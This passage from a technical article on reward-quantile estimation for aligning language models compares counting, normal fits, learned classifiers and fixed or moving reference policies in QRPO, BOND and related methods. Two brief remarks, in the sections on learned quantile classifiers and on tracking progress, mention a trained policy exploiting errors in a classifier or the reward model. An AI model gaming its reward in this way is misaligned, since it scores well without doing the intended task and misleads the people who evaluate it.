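In a simple regression where the inputs explain only a small part of the quantile, training with one reference sample per prompt would need about three times as many training answers as training with exact quantiles to reach the same precision. QRPO had nearly 200,000 offline training answers on Magpie-Air, which was enough to tolerate this loss of precision. By the same calculation, using more than 20 reference samples should help only a little, as long as the model learns general features and F̂ itself is the reward.

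This averaging fails if a model trains long enough to memorise individual targets. In the chat experiments the model saw each answer only once, so the success of K = 1 at β = 0.0003 does not imply that one stored sample would be enough for several passes over the data.

Training also needs more samples as the judged answers improve. Among answers from a policy of best-of-N quality, the variance of the sampling error in F̂ is (N + 1)/K times the variance of the true quantiles. For N of 2 or more, the ratio for log F is nearly the same. The ratio grows with N because the answers cluster near the top of the scale, and the true differences between them shrink faster than the errors do. For methods that judge the current policy's own answers against a fixed reference, including vBoN and InfAlign-CTRL, a value of K that works at the start of training may therefore be too small by the end.

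In the vBoN runs that compared values of K, the target was best-of-10, so the ratio at K = 32 would be 0.34 for a fully trained policy. Amini and colleagues also trained towards best-of-512 with 200 samples, where the ratio would be 2.6. Keeping it at 0.34 for that target would take about 1,500 samples per prompt. The success of K = 32 is therefore weak evidence that 32 samples would be enough for policies that move much further from the reference. J-BOND needs fewer samples partly because it aims only at best-of-2 relative to a reference that moves with the policy, which gives a ratio of 1.5 with two samples.

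More samples do not help if they come from the wrong distribution. Matrenok and colleagues drew their reference answers at temperature 1 without truncating unlikely words, so the answers followed the reference policy's own distribution. In early experiments, a lower temperature and tighter truncation produced less varied reference scores and trained models that performed worse. Under those settings, each answer is compared with a narrower set of reference answers, so as K grows, its estimated quantile converges to a value different from its quantile under the reference policy.

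## Learning or fitting the quantile function instead of counting

Counting estimates each prompt's quantiles from scratch. Sessa and colleagues point out that a good estimate for one prompt therefore doesn't improve the estimate for another, even when their score distributions are very similar. For example, two requests to summarise a news story may well produce scores with the same centre and spread, so 100 scored answers to one ought to help estimate the quantiles for the other.

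A trainer can share information between prompts by assuming a shape for the score distribution and predicting its parameters, or by training a model to output the quantile directly. Both methods introduce some systematic error but reduce noise.

### Assuming a normal distribution

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, needed a "good enough" score for each prompt. For helpfulness, they set this score, r_ref, to the 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores and trained on the reward log σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score. This reward rises almost one for one with r when r is well below r_ref and flattens out when r is above it.

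To find the percentile, they drew 64 answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, scored them, and computed the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. They then trained one model to predict the mean from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, any percentile is the predicted mean plus s predicted standard deviations. The value of s is 1.04 for the 85th percentile and 0.7 for roughly the 75th, which they used when training for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

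This gives the score at a chosen quantile, while QRPO and similar methods need the quantile of a given score. The same two predictions supply that as well:

F̂(x, y) = G( (r(x, y) − μ̂(x)) / σ̂(x) )

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and G is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. QRPO would be less forgiving of bad predictions, though. An error in r_ref shifts the rewards of all answers well below it by about the same amount, which does little harm in Wang and colleagues' PPO training but would change QRPO's targets.

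How much does the assumption gain when it is true? Suppose the trainer fits the normal curve to a prompt's own K scores, without any prediction across prompts. For an answer z standard deviations above the mean, the variance of the estimated quantile is approximately

φ(z)² · (1 + z²/2) / K

where φ is the normal density. Counting has variance F(1 − F)/K. The last column shows how many times more samples counting needs for the same variance.

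| z | F | K × variance, counting | K × variance, normal fit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.159 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.134 | 0.088 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.0087 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.0013 | 0.00011 | 12 |

At the median, fitting a normal distribution to 64 samples is about as precise as counting with 100, a fairly modest gain. The gain is large only far out in the tail, where a count would usually saturate while the fitted curve keeps rising.

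### When the shape is wrong

Now suppose the scores on a prompt follow a gamma distribution with shape 7, flipped so that the long tail is on the low side. The skewness is −0.76, about the same as on the most skewed of the four heavily sampled prompts described earlier. With unlimited samples, the fitted mean and standard deviation are exactly right and the quantiles are still wrong:

| True quantile | Quantile from the normal fit |
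|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 |

Counting has the smaller mean squared error once K exceeds about 40 samples for a median answer, or about 20 for an answer at the 95th percentile.

An error of 0.03 near the top matters for QRPO at small β, which depends on that region. At β = 0.01, only 1.5 per cent of reference answers would exceed QRPO's threshold, instead of about 5 per cent. At β = 0.0003, a setting from the QRPO chat experiments, none would, because the best possible score in this example gets an estimate of 0.996 and the threshold is 0.998.

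Like the curve that vBoN fits, a normal fit also gives different estimates when the scores are rescaled nonlinearly.

In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) plotted score distributions for 12 pairs of language model and reward model and found them mostly smooth, with a few modes and sometimes a skew. For one pair, Qwen with the ArmoRM reward model, the distributions for the large majority of prompts had their longer tail on the low side.

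Raman and colleagues also compared three ways of estimating the distribution from 90 scored answers per prompt: a normal fit, a skew-normal fit (which adds a parameter for asymmetry), and kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each observed score and averages the curves. They used each estimate to decide which prompts should get further samples in best-of-N. Kernel density estimation gave the best median result in 29 of 36 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. The skew-normal fit usually did worse than the normal fit. The test measures how well each estimate guides the search for high scores, so it gives only indirect evidence of quantile accuracy.

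Kernel smoothing turns each comparison with a reference sample from a hard 0 or 1 into a gradual step, which pulls quantile estimates towards the middle. With normal scores and the bandwidth rule that Raman and colleagues used, an answer whose true quantile is 0.977 gets an estimate of about 0.960 on average at K = 20 and 0.968 at K = 90. This error disappears as K grows, unlike the error from a wrong shape.

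### How well a prompt predicts its own scores

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that Wang and colleagues did not report how accurate their two predictors were. There is a theoretical reason to doubt their accuracy, since Bradley–Terry training does not fix the level of the scores on a prompt, so the mean score might not be learnable from the prompt.

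In practice, a prompt's mean reward can be partly predicted from the prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, drew 32 answers to each from five language models, and computed the mean scores. They fitted a linear model to predict the mean from an off-the-shelf embedding of the prompt and tested it on held-out prompts. The predictions explained 46 to 59 per cent of the variance in the means with one reward model and 22 to 45 per cent with two others. Some of this came from distinguishing the four categories. Within mathematics, the R² for one of the reward models was between −0.21 and 0.18, where a negative value means that predicting the category average would have been better.

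A predictor with an R² of 0.5 estimates quantiles more accurately when the prompts' mean scores are closer together. Suppose the means vary as much as the scores of answers to a single prompt, and that those scores are normal with a known standard deviation. The predicted quantile of a median answer then has a standard error of 0.23, about the same as counting with five samples. If the means vary twice as much, the prediction is only as accurate as counting with two samples, or with 14 if they vary half as much. A predictor built on a fine-tuned language model might do better than a linear one, but on these numbers, prediction alone looks like a poor substitute for even 20 reference samples.

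It looks more useful as a starting point for a count. If a model predicts the quantile q and its prediction is worth about m samples, a trainer who has also drawn K reference samples, c of which score no higher, can use

(m·q + c) / (m + K)

Add-one smoothing is the special case m = 1 and q = 1. With m = 5 and K = 3, the standard error for a median answer is about 0.18, compared with 0.29 for counting alone. The prediction's weight shrinks as K grows, which limits the damage from a bad prediction. None of the four quantile methods tries this combination, although it seems natural when K is small.

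### Learning the quantile from single comparisons

Sessa and colleagues tested a learned quantile model that assumes no shape. They started from a copy of the reference policy and trained it as a binary classifier. Its input is a prompt and an answer. For each prompt in the batch, they drew one reference answer and set the label to 1 if it scored no higher than the answer being judged, and to 0 otherwise. If the classifier outputs q, its average cross-entropy loss is

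−F log q − (1 − F) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = F. A single label is as noisy as a count with K = 1, but the classifier can average over thousands of similar prompts and answers, while the count has only the one comparison.

They trained the classifier and the policy at the same time, on the news summarisation task with best-of-8 as the target. The policy's divergences from the best-of-8 distribution, in both directions, were "very comparable" to those from a run that estimated quantiles by counting, and its log quantiles were comparable too. Their standard setup for counting used 16 reference samples per prompt, so the result is encouraging for a model that needed only one.

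The test is also coarse. Sessa and colleagues judged both runs with estimates from 32 reference samples, and a policy of best-of-8 quality beats all 32 a fifth of the time, so differences among the best answers would mostly not show up. They compared the trained policies on only one task and with one value of N, and did not check the classifier's outputs against accurate quantiles. They call the approach quite naive.

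One weakness is that the classifier's output isn't guaranteed to rise with the score. If two answers had true quantiles of 0.45 and 0.55, and the classifier's errors on them were independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would rank them in the wrong order about 8 per cent of the time. Counting against shared reference samples never ranks a higher-scoring answer below a lower-scoring one, however small K is.

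A policy in training might also learn to exploit such errors. If a classifier reads the text, an answer can gain quantile through features that the classifier overrates, whereas with counting it can only do so by getting a higher score. The classifier is in effect a second learned reward model. Training it alongside the policy may limit the problem if it continues to be trained on the policy's recent answers.

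A better design would probably give the model the prompt and the score instead of the prompt and the text. F depends on an answer only through its score, so a classifier that reads the text has to relearn much of the reward model before it can estimate the quantile well. A network that takes the score as an input can also be built so that its output always rises with the score, which restores the correct order. Sessa and colleagues suggest enforcing the order, and mention a normal distribution and quantile regression as other options.

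Quantile regression predicts the scores at fixed levels, such as the 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles. For level τ, the loss is τ times the size of the error when the observed score is above the prediction and 1 − τ times the size of the error when it is below. The τ-quantile minimises the average loss. As with the classifier, one reference score per prompt is enough for training. However, the predictions can cross, so that the predicted 80th percentile lies below the 70th. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the cause in a related setting, where the model predicts how likely a partly finished solution is to succeed. The standard method needs its levels chosen in advance and treats each one independently. A simple fix is to predict the lowest quantile and then a non-negative gap between each quantile and the next.

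### Uncertainty about the score of one answer

Some work also uses quantile regression to predict the score of a single answer, which is easy to confuse with estimating reward quantiles over the reference policy's answers. The reward model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024), for example, predicts 19 quantiles of that score, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These quantiles represent disagreement between annotators and noise in their labels, and they don't involve the reference policy.

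Suppose a reference policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, and half the annotators rate it 2 and half rate it 8. The distribution in Dorka's model should be wide, but the distribution of scores over reference answers has no width because there is only one answer. A 95th percentile of 8 in Dorka's model means that the most favourable raters give this answer about 8, and can't be used to infer how many reference answers it outscores.

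The two can be used together, since a trainer must still reduce the predicted distribution to one number before comparing answers. Dorka tried both the mean and a risk-averse summary that penalises answers some raters would dislike. The trainer could then convert either number into a reward quantile by counting.

### When the model that sets the standard changes

A learned quantile function stays valid for the whole run and later runs only as long as the reference policy stays fixed. Most research on this problem is about predicting pass rates for reinforcement learning on mathematics, where trainers want to know which problems the current policy will sometimes solve. With a pass/fail reward, the reference policy's pass rate p determines every quantile, so predicting p would be the same task as learning the quantile function.

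Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* that keeping a separate estimate for each prompt leaves unreliable estimates for prompts that training has rarely visited and stale ones for prompts it visited long ago. They instead use a small network that summarises the recent results on all prompts and predicts each prompt's pass rate from that summary. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) makes the same two criticisms.

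Qu and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on every prompt's history has a mean squared error at least as low as the best one based on a single prompt's history. The same is true of any extra information, and the theorem does not guarantee that a particular trained network will predict better. In their experiments, using the predictions to choose training prompts made training up to twice as fast as choosing them at random. Their selection rule also favours varied batches, so the speedup cannot be attributed to the predictor alone.

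*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures prediction error more directly. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which a result on one prompt also shifts the predictions for prompts with similar embeddings. Over 55 training steps with two Qwen models, the Gaussian process predicted the next batch's pass rates with consistently lower error than a moving average or a ridge regression. But the method treats each observed pass rate as if it contained no sampling error. After eight attempts at a prompt, for example, it takes the observed rate, clipped away from 0 and 1, as the true rate, and the noise in that rate also affects the predictions for similar prompts. Allowing for the noise would be an easy improvement.

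### Giving some prompts more samples

Instead of sharing information between prompts, a trainer can share out the samples unequally. Suppose there are P prompts and B samples in total, and that an estimate on prompt i has variance σᵢ² divided by its number of samples. The total variance is smallest when each prompt gets samples in proportion to σᵢ. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) gives the result for policy gradients:

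equal shares: P · Σσᵢ² / B

best allocation: (Σσᵢ)² / B

With continuous scores, the reward quantiles of reference answers are uniform on every prompt, so σᵢ² averages 1/6 on all of them. At the start of training, no prompt is therefore harder than any other, however widely its raw scores vary, and the formula can't improve on equal shares.

The best split of samples between prompts becomes uneven once the policy improves more on some prompts than on others. If its answers are at the median on one prompt and at the 95th percentile on another, the first prompt should get about 70 per cent of the samples, which cuts the total variance by 13 per cent compared with an even split. But this leaves fewer samples for the better answers, when QRPO at small β needs more there. With log F as the reward, poor answers also need more samples. For answers at the 5th percentile and the median, the best split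 is 81 to 19, which cuts the variance by 28 per cent.

The gains reported for pass/fail training are larger, but they concern the policy's own answers. Nguyen and colleagues gave more attempts to problems with predicted pass rates near one half, where the variance p(1 − p) is highest. At an average of eight attempts per problem, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 3.4 to 9.7 per cent. But for a 7-billion-parameter model at the same budget, the share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45 to 34 per cent. Each competition has only 30 problems.

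*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) allocates extra attempts in almost the opposite way. Its learned rule picks one problem at a time and favours those whose attempts have so far all passed or all failed, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical rewards. In the paper's example, two problems with mixed results get two attempts each, while the other two get five and seven. Raman and colleagues instead aimed to maximise the total best-of-N score. For every pair of models, giving extra samples to the prompts with the largest expected gain beat equal allocation on at least 76 per cent of batches of AlpacaEval prompts. Allocating samples in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores did no better than equal allocation. We therefore can't assume that an allocation rule that works for another purpose will also work for estimating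 quantiles.

Drawing more reference samples whenever an answer has beaten all of them so far would reduce saturation, but it biases the quantile estimate. Suppose a trainer draws ten samples and adds ten more only if the answer beats all of the first ten. For an answer whose true quantile is 0.95, the average estimate is 0.935, because first batches that overestimate the quantile are averaged with new samples, while those that underestimate it are left unchanged. To keep the estimate unbiased, the trainer has to choose the number of samples without looking at the comparisons that will be counted, for instance from a prediction or from a pilot batch that is then left out of the count.

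## Keeping the reference policy fixed or letting it follow the trained policy

With a fixed reference policy, saturation gets worse as the trained policy improves, because more of its answers beat every reference sample. Switching to a newer reference model, whose samples are harder to beat, reduces this saturation, but it also changes what the quantile measures and how far the policy has moved by the end of training.

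### Saturation under a fixed reference

An answer with true quantile F beats all K reference samples with probability F^K. For a policy of best-of-N quality, this probability averages N/(N + K). At β = 0.1, QRPO's optimal policy resembles best-of-11, so the average is 79 per cent with three reference samples and 35 per cent with 20. QRPO's exact optimum gives 75 and 33 per cent. At β = 0.003, the policy resembles best-of-334, and 77 per cent of its answers would beat all 100 samples if 100 were drawn.

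Offline QRPO is less affected by this because it scores a fixed set of training answers, so the saturated share is the same at the end of a run as at the start. The share grows in vBoN and InfAlign-CTRL because they score answers from the policy being trained.

Saturated estimates still carry some information. With K = 20, an answer at the 95th percentile saturates 36 per cent of the time and one at the 99th percentile 82 per cent of the time, so the better answer still gets a higher reward on average. Training can use that difference if it draws fresh reference samples or averages over many prompts. On a single prompt with stored samples, however, every answer above the highest stored score gets a reward of exactly 1, so the reward can't separate those answers.

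The K stored scores limit what a policy can learn from one prompt. At best, the policy moves all its probability to answers that beat the highest stored score, and the KL penalty keeps those answers in the same relative proportions as under the reference policy. Their average true quantile is (2K + 1)/(2K + 2), which is also the win rate of best-of-(2K + 1). With three stored samples the limit is 87.5 per cent, and lowering β can't raise it. A policy can exceed this limit only by applying what it learned on other prompts, some of which have stronger stored samples.

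Algorithms that centre rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt also get no update from a group in which every answer saturates. When eight answers from a policy of best-of-11 quality are compared with the same reference samples, all eight saturate 50 per cent of the time with K = 3 and 3 per cent with K = 20.

Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once a model has improved far beyond its reference. They expect training in rounds, with a new reference for each round, would solve this, but they kept the reference fixed in their experiments.

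### The two jobs of the reference policy

Answers sampled from the reference policy define the quantile, and the KL penalty measures how far the trained policy is from the reference policy. A trainer can update the reference policy for either of these uses or for both.

Keeping it fixed is the default. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes how preference training almost always measures the penalty from the initial fine-tuned model, whereas PPO in its original form used the policy's own previous version. The methods in this field differ as follows:

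| Method | Answers compared with | KL penalty measured from |
|---|---|---|
| InfAlign-CTRL, vBoN, QRPO | the starting model | the starting model |
| Iterative BOND | a copy of the policy, replaced at intervals | the same copy |
| J-BOND | a running average of the policy's weights | the same average |
| GRPO | the policy's other answers to the prompt | usually the starting model |

GRPO keeps its standard fully up to date, but it doesn't compute a quantile. Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, give its formula for the advantage of answer i:

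Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a group with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the advantages are −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. Ranks would be evenly spaced, but GRPO gives the last answer most of the credit because its raw score is much higher than the others. GRPO therefore removes differences in mean and spread between prompts, but its advantages still depend on the shape of the score distribution.

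Groups with identical rewards give GRPO no training signal. Liao and colleagues tried to recover some by adding a second reference, a frozen copy of the model from the previous round of training. One version of their reward records whether an answer matches the current model's majority answer, and the other whether it matches the older model's. They show that the older model can't help when the current answers all agree, because each answer then gets the same comparison and centring subtracts it. The older model also can't help when every answer in a group has saturated. A reference strong enough to beat some of the answers does help in that case.

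### BOND's experiments

Sessa and colleagues tested a moving reference on the news summarisation task described earlier. Iterative BOND trains the policy towards the best-of-n distribution of a reference, which starts as the fine-tuned model and is replaced by the current policy every 1,000 steps. They compared iterative BOND at n = 2 and n = 4 with ordinary BOND, which kept the original reference, at n = 4, 8 and 16.

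With a fixed reference policy, reward and log quantile levelled off early, and sooner for smaller N. When the reference followed the trained policy, both kept rising, faster for n = 4 than for n = 2. The moving reference let the policy move further from the original model, but at equal KL divergence from that model, both kinds of run had essentially the same log quantiles.

The plateau at N = 4 is also weaker evidence against a fixed reference than it looks. A policy trained to match best-of-4 should stop improving at that level, and a trainer who wants more can choose a larger N. With 16 reference samples, only a fifth of a best-of-4 policy's answers would saturate, so the plateau mostly reflects the objective. The experiment does show that a trainer can keep improving the policy without choosing N in advance, with only small values of n needed in each round.

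J-BOND replaces the sudden updates with gradual ones. After every step, it sets the reference weights to

θ_ref ← (1 − η) · θ_ref + η · θ

where θ stands for the weights of the policy in training. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, Sessa and colleagues compared η = 0.02 with copying the policy every 50 steps. Reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the run with the running average stayed closer to the original model and so had the better trade-off between reward and divergence.

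They regard averaging the reference weights with η = 0.02 and replacing the copy every 50 steps as roughly equivalent in speed. But the averaged weights are 49 steps old on average, while the replaced copy is about 25. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using a reference that lags further behind, rather than from the averaging itself.

On the 2-billion-parameter model, they tried η values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and reward rose faster with larger values. They also added a KL penalty towards the moving reference, at four strengths from 0 to 2. Stronger penalties slowed the policy's movement away from the original model and improved the trade-off. Both results fit their general advice that a reference that moves too slowly limits optimisation and one that moves too fast makes training unstable, although they did not find where instability begins in these tests.

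### How rounds combine

A moving reference changes the goal of training as well as the signal. The change is easy to calculate for best-of-n. One round produces the policy

π₁ = n · π_ref · F^(n−1)

where F is the quantile against the original reference. An answer matches or beats a draw from π₁ only if it matches or beats all n of the reference answers from which that draw was chosen, so its quantile against π₁ is F^n. The second round multiplies π₁ by n · (F^n)^(n−1), which gives

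π₂ = n² · π_ref · F^(n²−1)

Two rounds of best-of-n, with the second sampling from the policy the first produced, give exactly best-of-n², as Sessa and colleagues observe. The first round turns the log quantile log F into n · log F. Recomputing the quantiles therefore multiplies the reward by n without changing its shape, so each round has a stronger effect than the one before. After M rounds, the policy reaches best-of-n^M. If the trainer updated the reference policy only in the KL penalty and kept the original log quantiles as the reward, the policy would reach best-of-(M(n − 1) + 1). With n = 2, ten rounds reach best-of-1,024 when the quantiles are recomputed and best-of-11 when they are not.

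This compounding also explains the linear increase in J-BOND's divergence that Sessa and colleagues report. By the formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-N, the first doubling of N adds 0.19, the next two add 0.44 and 0.57, and the amount eventually levels off at about 0.69. If rounds take equal time, the divergence should soon grow almost linearly.

QRPO is different because its reward is F, not log F. Matrenok and colleagues prove that several rounds of training, each measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy, have the same optimum as a single round with a smaller β. For example, two rounds at β match one round at β/2. They use this to argue that several rounds with a larger β can safely replace one round with a small β. The proof multiplies the policy by the same factor exp(r/β) in each round, so it requires a fixed reward, but a quantile reward changes when the reference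 changes.

To see by how much, let F₁ be an answer's quantile against the policy that is optimal after the first round:

F₁ = ( e^(F/β) − 1 ) / ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

At β = 0.1, an answer at the original 90th percentile falls to the 37th percentile against the new policy, and one at the 99th percentile falls to the 90th. The second round then leads to

π₂ ∝ π_ref · exp( (F + F₁)/β )

whereas the theorem assumes exp(2F/β). The table gives the win rate over the original reference after two rounds.

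| Two rounds of | First-round reward reused | Quantiles recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.875 (best-of-7) | 0.941 (best-of-16) |
| QRPO at β = 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.989 |

The KL divergence of QRPO's policy from the original is 2.0 in the first column and 3.5 in the second. To reach the same win rate as the two recomputed rounds, a single round would need β ≈ 0.011, which is about a ninth of the original β instead of half. Cautious rounds are still partly justified, because each one moves the policy only a limited distance from its predecessor. But if training gets close to the optimum in each round, a trainer who uses the theorem to plan the total distance will overshoot by a wide margin.

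Reusing the original quantiles would make the theorem apply again, but it breaks something else in QRPO. F is uniform only under the policy that defines it. If the KL penalty moves to π₁ while the quantile stays with the original reference, the partition function becomes

Z = ( e^(1/β) + 1 ) / 2

If the reference moves to the trained policy but the quantiles still come from the original reference, QRPO's threshold, β log Z, rises from 0.77 to 0.93 at β = 0.1. The new value is correct only if the first round ended exactly at its optimum, which real training doesn't do. Recomputing the quantiles against the new reference avoids this problem, because answers sampled from that reference have uniform quantiles against it, however well the previous round went. QRPO should therefore use the same policy to define the quantile and anchor the penalty. Policy-gradient methods don't use Z, so they can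 use different policies for the two.

### Where a moving reference leads

Nothing stops repeated best-of-n before the policy gives only the highest-scoring answers. J-BOND has the same tendency, because both of its KL terms measure distance from the moving reference and nothing pulls the policy back towards the original.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, analyse a running-average anchor for the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, and their equations show why it has no resting point. Suppose that the reward gradient g and the local curvature λ of the KL divergence hardly change over many steps. With learning rate α and J-BOND's definition of η, the policy settles into moving by

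α·g · η / ( η + αβλ )

per step. At η = 0, a fixed anchor, the movement is zero because the penalty eventually balances the reward. With any positive η, the policy keeps going for as long as the reward has a slope. The penalty then limits the speed of the policy and no longer limits its distance from where it started. The formula also agrees with the finding that larger values of η raise reward faster. In the same notation, their condition for stability is αβλ < 2 − η, applied to the largest curvature, so a faster anchor leaves slightly less room for a high learning rate or a strong penalty.

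Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, prove that repeated best-of-n over a finite set of possible answers converges to an equilibrium of a game between two copies of the policy. Each copy maximises its average log quantile against the other. Without any pull towards the original model, the equilibrium policy gives only top-scoring answers. When they mix some of the original reference back in after every round, the process converges to an equilibrium in which each player's objective also includes a KL penalty, with weight β, for its distance from the original.

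Such a penalty doesn't guarantee that the policy stops changing early. Suppose each round exactly maximizes the log quantile against the previous policy minus β times the divergence from the original policy. If the previous policy was best-of-N, the new one is best-of-(1 + N/β). Starting from the original policy with β = 0.5, N goes from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31 and keeps growing. With β = 2, it goes from 1 to 1.5 and 1.75 and settles at 2. With continuous scores, the process therefore stops only if β is above 1, which is far higher than usual. With a finite set of answers there is always an equilibrium, but at small β the policy may reach it only after concentrating on a few answers with scores at or near the maximum.

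The log of the quantile causes this. Yang and colleagues replace it with the quantile itself, using mid-ranks for ties, and call the method WIND, for "win rate dominance". Its reward is the probability of beating the current policy, while its penalty is still measured against the original reference policy. This game has exactly one equilibrium for every positive β. A version of GRPO that ranked the rewards in each group instead of standardising them would have much the same objective.

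On the uniform scale, the equilibrium is simple to compute. At β = 0.1, it compares with the optimum under a fixed reference as follows:

| At β = 0.1 | Fixed reference | Current policy as opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence from the original | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Original percentile of the median answer | 93rd | 99th |
| Share of answers below the original median | 0.7% | 7% |

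The second policy has moved twice as far but has the same win rate over the original model. It gives many more excellent answers, but also ten times as many poor ones. It would beat the first policy directly 71 per cent of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether the developer cares more about outperforming strong competitors or avoiding bad answers. The usual win rate over the original model can't distinguish the two policies.

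Yang and colleagues also prove that WIND converges exponentially when its updates are exact. The KL divergence to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ in each round, where η is now WIND's step size and can be at most β. At β = 0.1, even the largest step size guarantees a reduction of only about 1 per cent per round, so halving the divergence could take 70 rounds. With sampled answers, the bound has further terms for sampling error and for errors in the preference model. The preference-model term is 2/β times the largest error in any comparison, so one badly judged pair of answers can make the guarantee useless when β is small.

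Another of their theorems bounds the distance between the equilibria with and without the logarithm. The bound falls exponentially as β shrinks, at a rate that depends on how likely the best answers are under the reference policy. For language models, any particular answer is so unlikely that the bound isn't useful. Even in their toy experiment, which has 100 equally likely answers, the bound is about 300 at β = 0.01, while the distance can't exceed 2. The two equilibria were still very close in that experiment when β was small.

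An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives a little evidence about what happens to language models over several rounds. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, using WIND, SPPO (another self-play method) and a variant of J-BOND. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 to 7.85 and then 7.78. SPPO also fell, from 8.03 to 7.91, while WIND rose from 7.99 to 8.20. Yang and colleagues also report regressions for both rival methods on three benchmarks that don't use a model as judge. But on one of these, grade-school mathematics, the J-BOND variant scored 76.12 after both the first and the third round, and none of the results have error bars. Yang and colleagues, who proposed WIND, also implemented the J-BOND variant themselves. The experiment doesn't show that a moving reference causes decline, because WIND's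 opponent moved too. One difference is that WIND kept its penalty tied to the original model, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of that feature.

### Comparisons outside BOND

The experiment described earlier, in which Balashankar and colleagues found similar standard win rates for InfAlign-CTRL and GRPO, may not compare a fixed standard with one that follows the policy. They write that they held the base policy of GRPO's sampling fixed and ran only one iteration of its outer loop. This most plainly means that GRPO drew its groups from a frozen model, so its standard did not follow the policy either. It could also mean that only the model behind the KL penalty stayed frozen while the groups came from the current policy.

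In the first case, the experiment compares quantiles with standardised scores under the same fixed sampling policy. In the second, it includes a moving standard, but over only two epochs, and it changes the reward and the sampling together. Either way, it supports the limited conclusion that stored comparisons with a fixed reference can match GRPO's centring when both methods score about the same number of answers. It doesn't show whether GRPO would have done better over a longer run with repeated updates. InfAlign-CTRL's advantage under best-of-4 sampling is little evidence about the reference, since its reward transform is designed for that procedure and GRPO's reward is not.

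More recent work has tested reference updates directly, mostly by moving the KL anchor in methods that don't use quantiles. Zhang and Ba replaced GRPO's fixed anchor with a running average and also changed how they estimate the KL divergence. The two changes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent. On seven question-answering datasets where the model could use a search engine, the average relative improvement over GRPO was 35.6 per cent. Because these figures combine both changes, they don't show how much the moving anchor contributed.

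*ARMOR* (2026), a method that stabilises reinforcement learning with samples from an earlier "anchor" policy, isolates the effect better. It compares runs that replace the anchor after 80, 120 or 160 steps with a run that never replaces it. All of them beat the baseline, and the runs with resets reached higher performance than the run without. The quality of the anchor mattered too. In one test, training started either from a checkpoint at peak performance or from a later one whose performance had already dropped. Both models improved, but the one that started from the better checkpoint reached a markedly higher final level. Replacing the reference on a fixed schedule is therefore risky, since a copy taken after the policy has begun to deteriorate is a worse reference.

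*ADPO* (2025) compared fixed and moving references, with mixed results. It trained small networks, with 128-dimensional hidden layers, on noisy preferences for 80 epochs. The fixed reference was frozen after a short pre-training phase, while the moving one copied the current policy every five epochs. The moving reference did 5 to 11 per cent better in three of four noisy scenarios, but the fixed one did slightly better when the data distribution shifted. The paper therefore recommends a fixed reference for learning offline from a teacher's answers. That setting is close to QRPO's main one, but results from such small networks are weak evidence about language models.

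*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO can also saturate. DPO rewards the policy for preferring the better answer more strongly than the reference does. If a fixed reference gives that answer almost no probability, even a small increase in the policy's probability makes the margin very large. The loss then flattens and learning stops, although the policy may still rarely give the answer. Updating the reference keeps the margin moderate. Much the same happens with quantiles, where a reference that is too weak also makes partial success indistinguishable from complete success.

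On balance, these studies favour updating the reference during long training runs on the policy's own answers. They don't establish how often to update a quantile reference, which only BOND has tested directly. Liao and colleagues refresh their historical reference every round, but note that this does not prove that a fixed one must become uninformative.

### Keeping track of progress

With a fixed reference, the trainer can measure progress without extra work by averaging F̂ over the policy's answers. This average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's win rate over the starting model. Saturation limits only how well F̂ distinguishes individual answers, so it doesn't bias the average.

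With a moving reference, the average quantile no longer measures progress. A policy that stays at best-of-2 quality relative to its reference has an average quantile of two thirds after every round. The training curve would be equally flat if the policy had stalled, was steadily improving, or had started to exploit the reward model. Training also takes more compute, because the trainer has to draw new samples instead of reusing a stored set.

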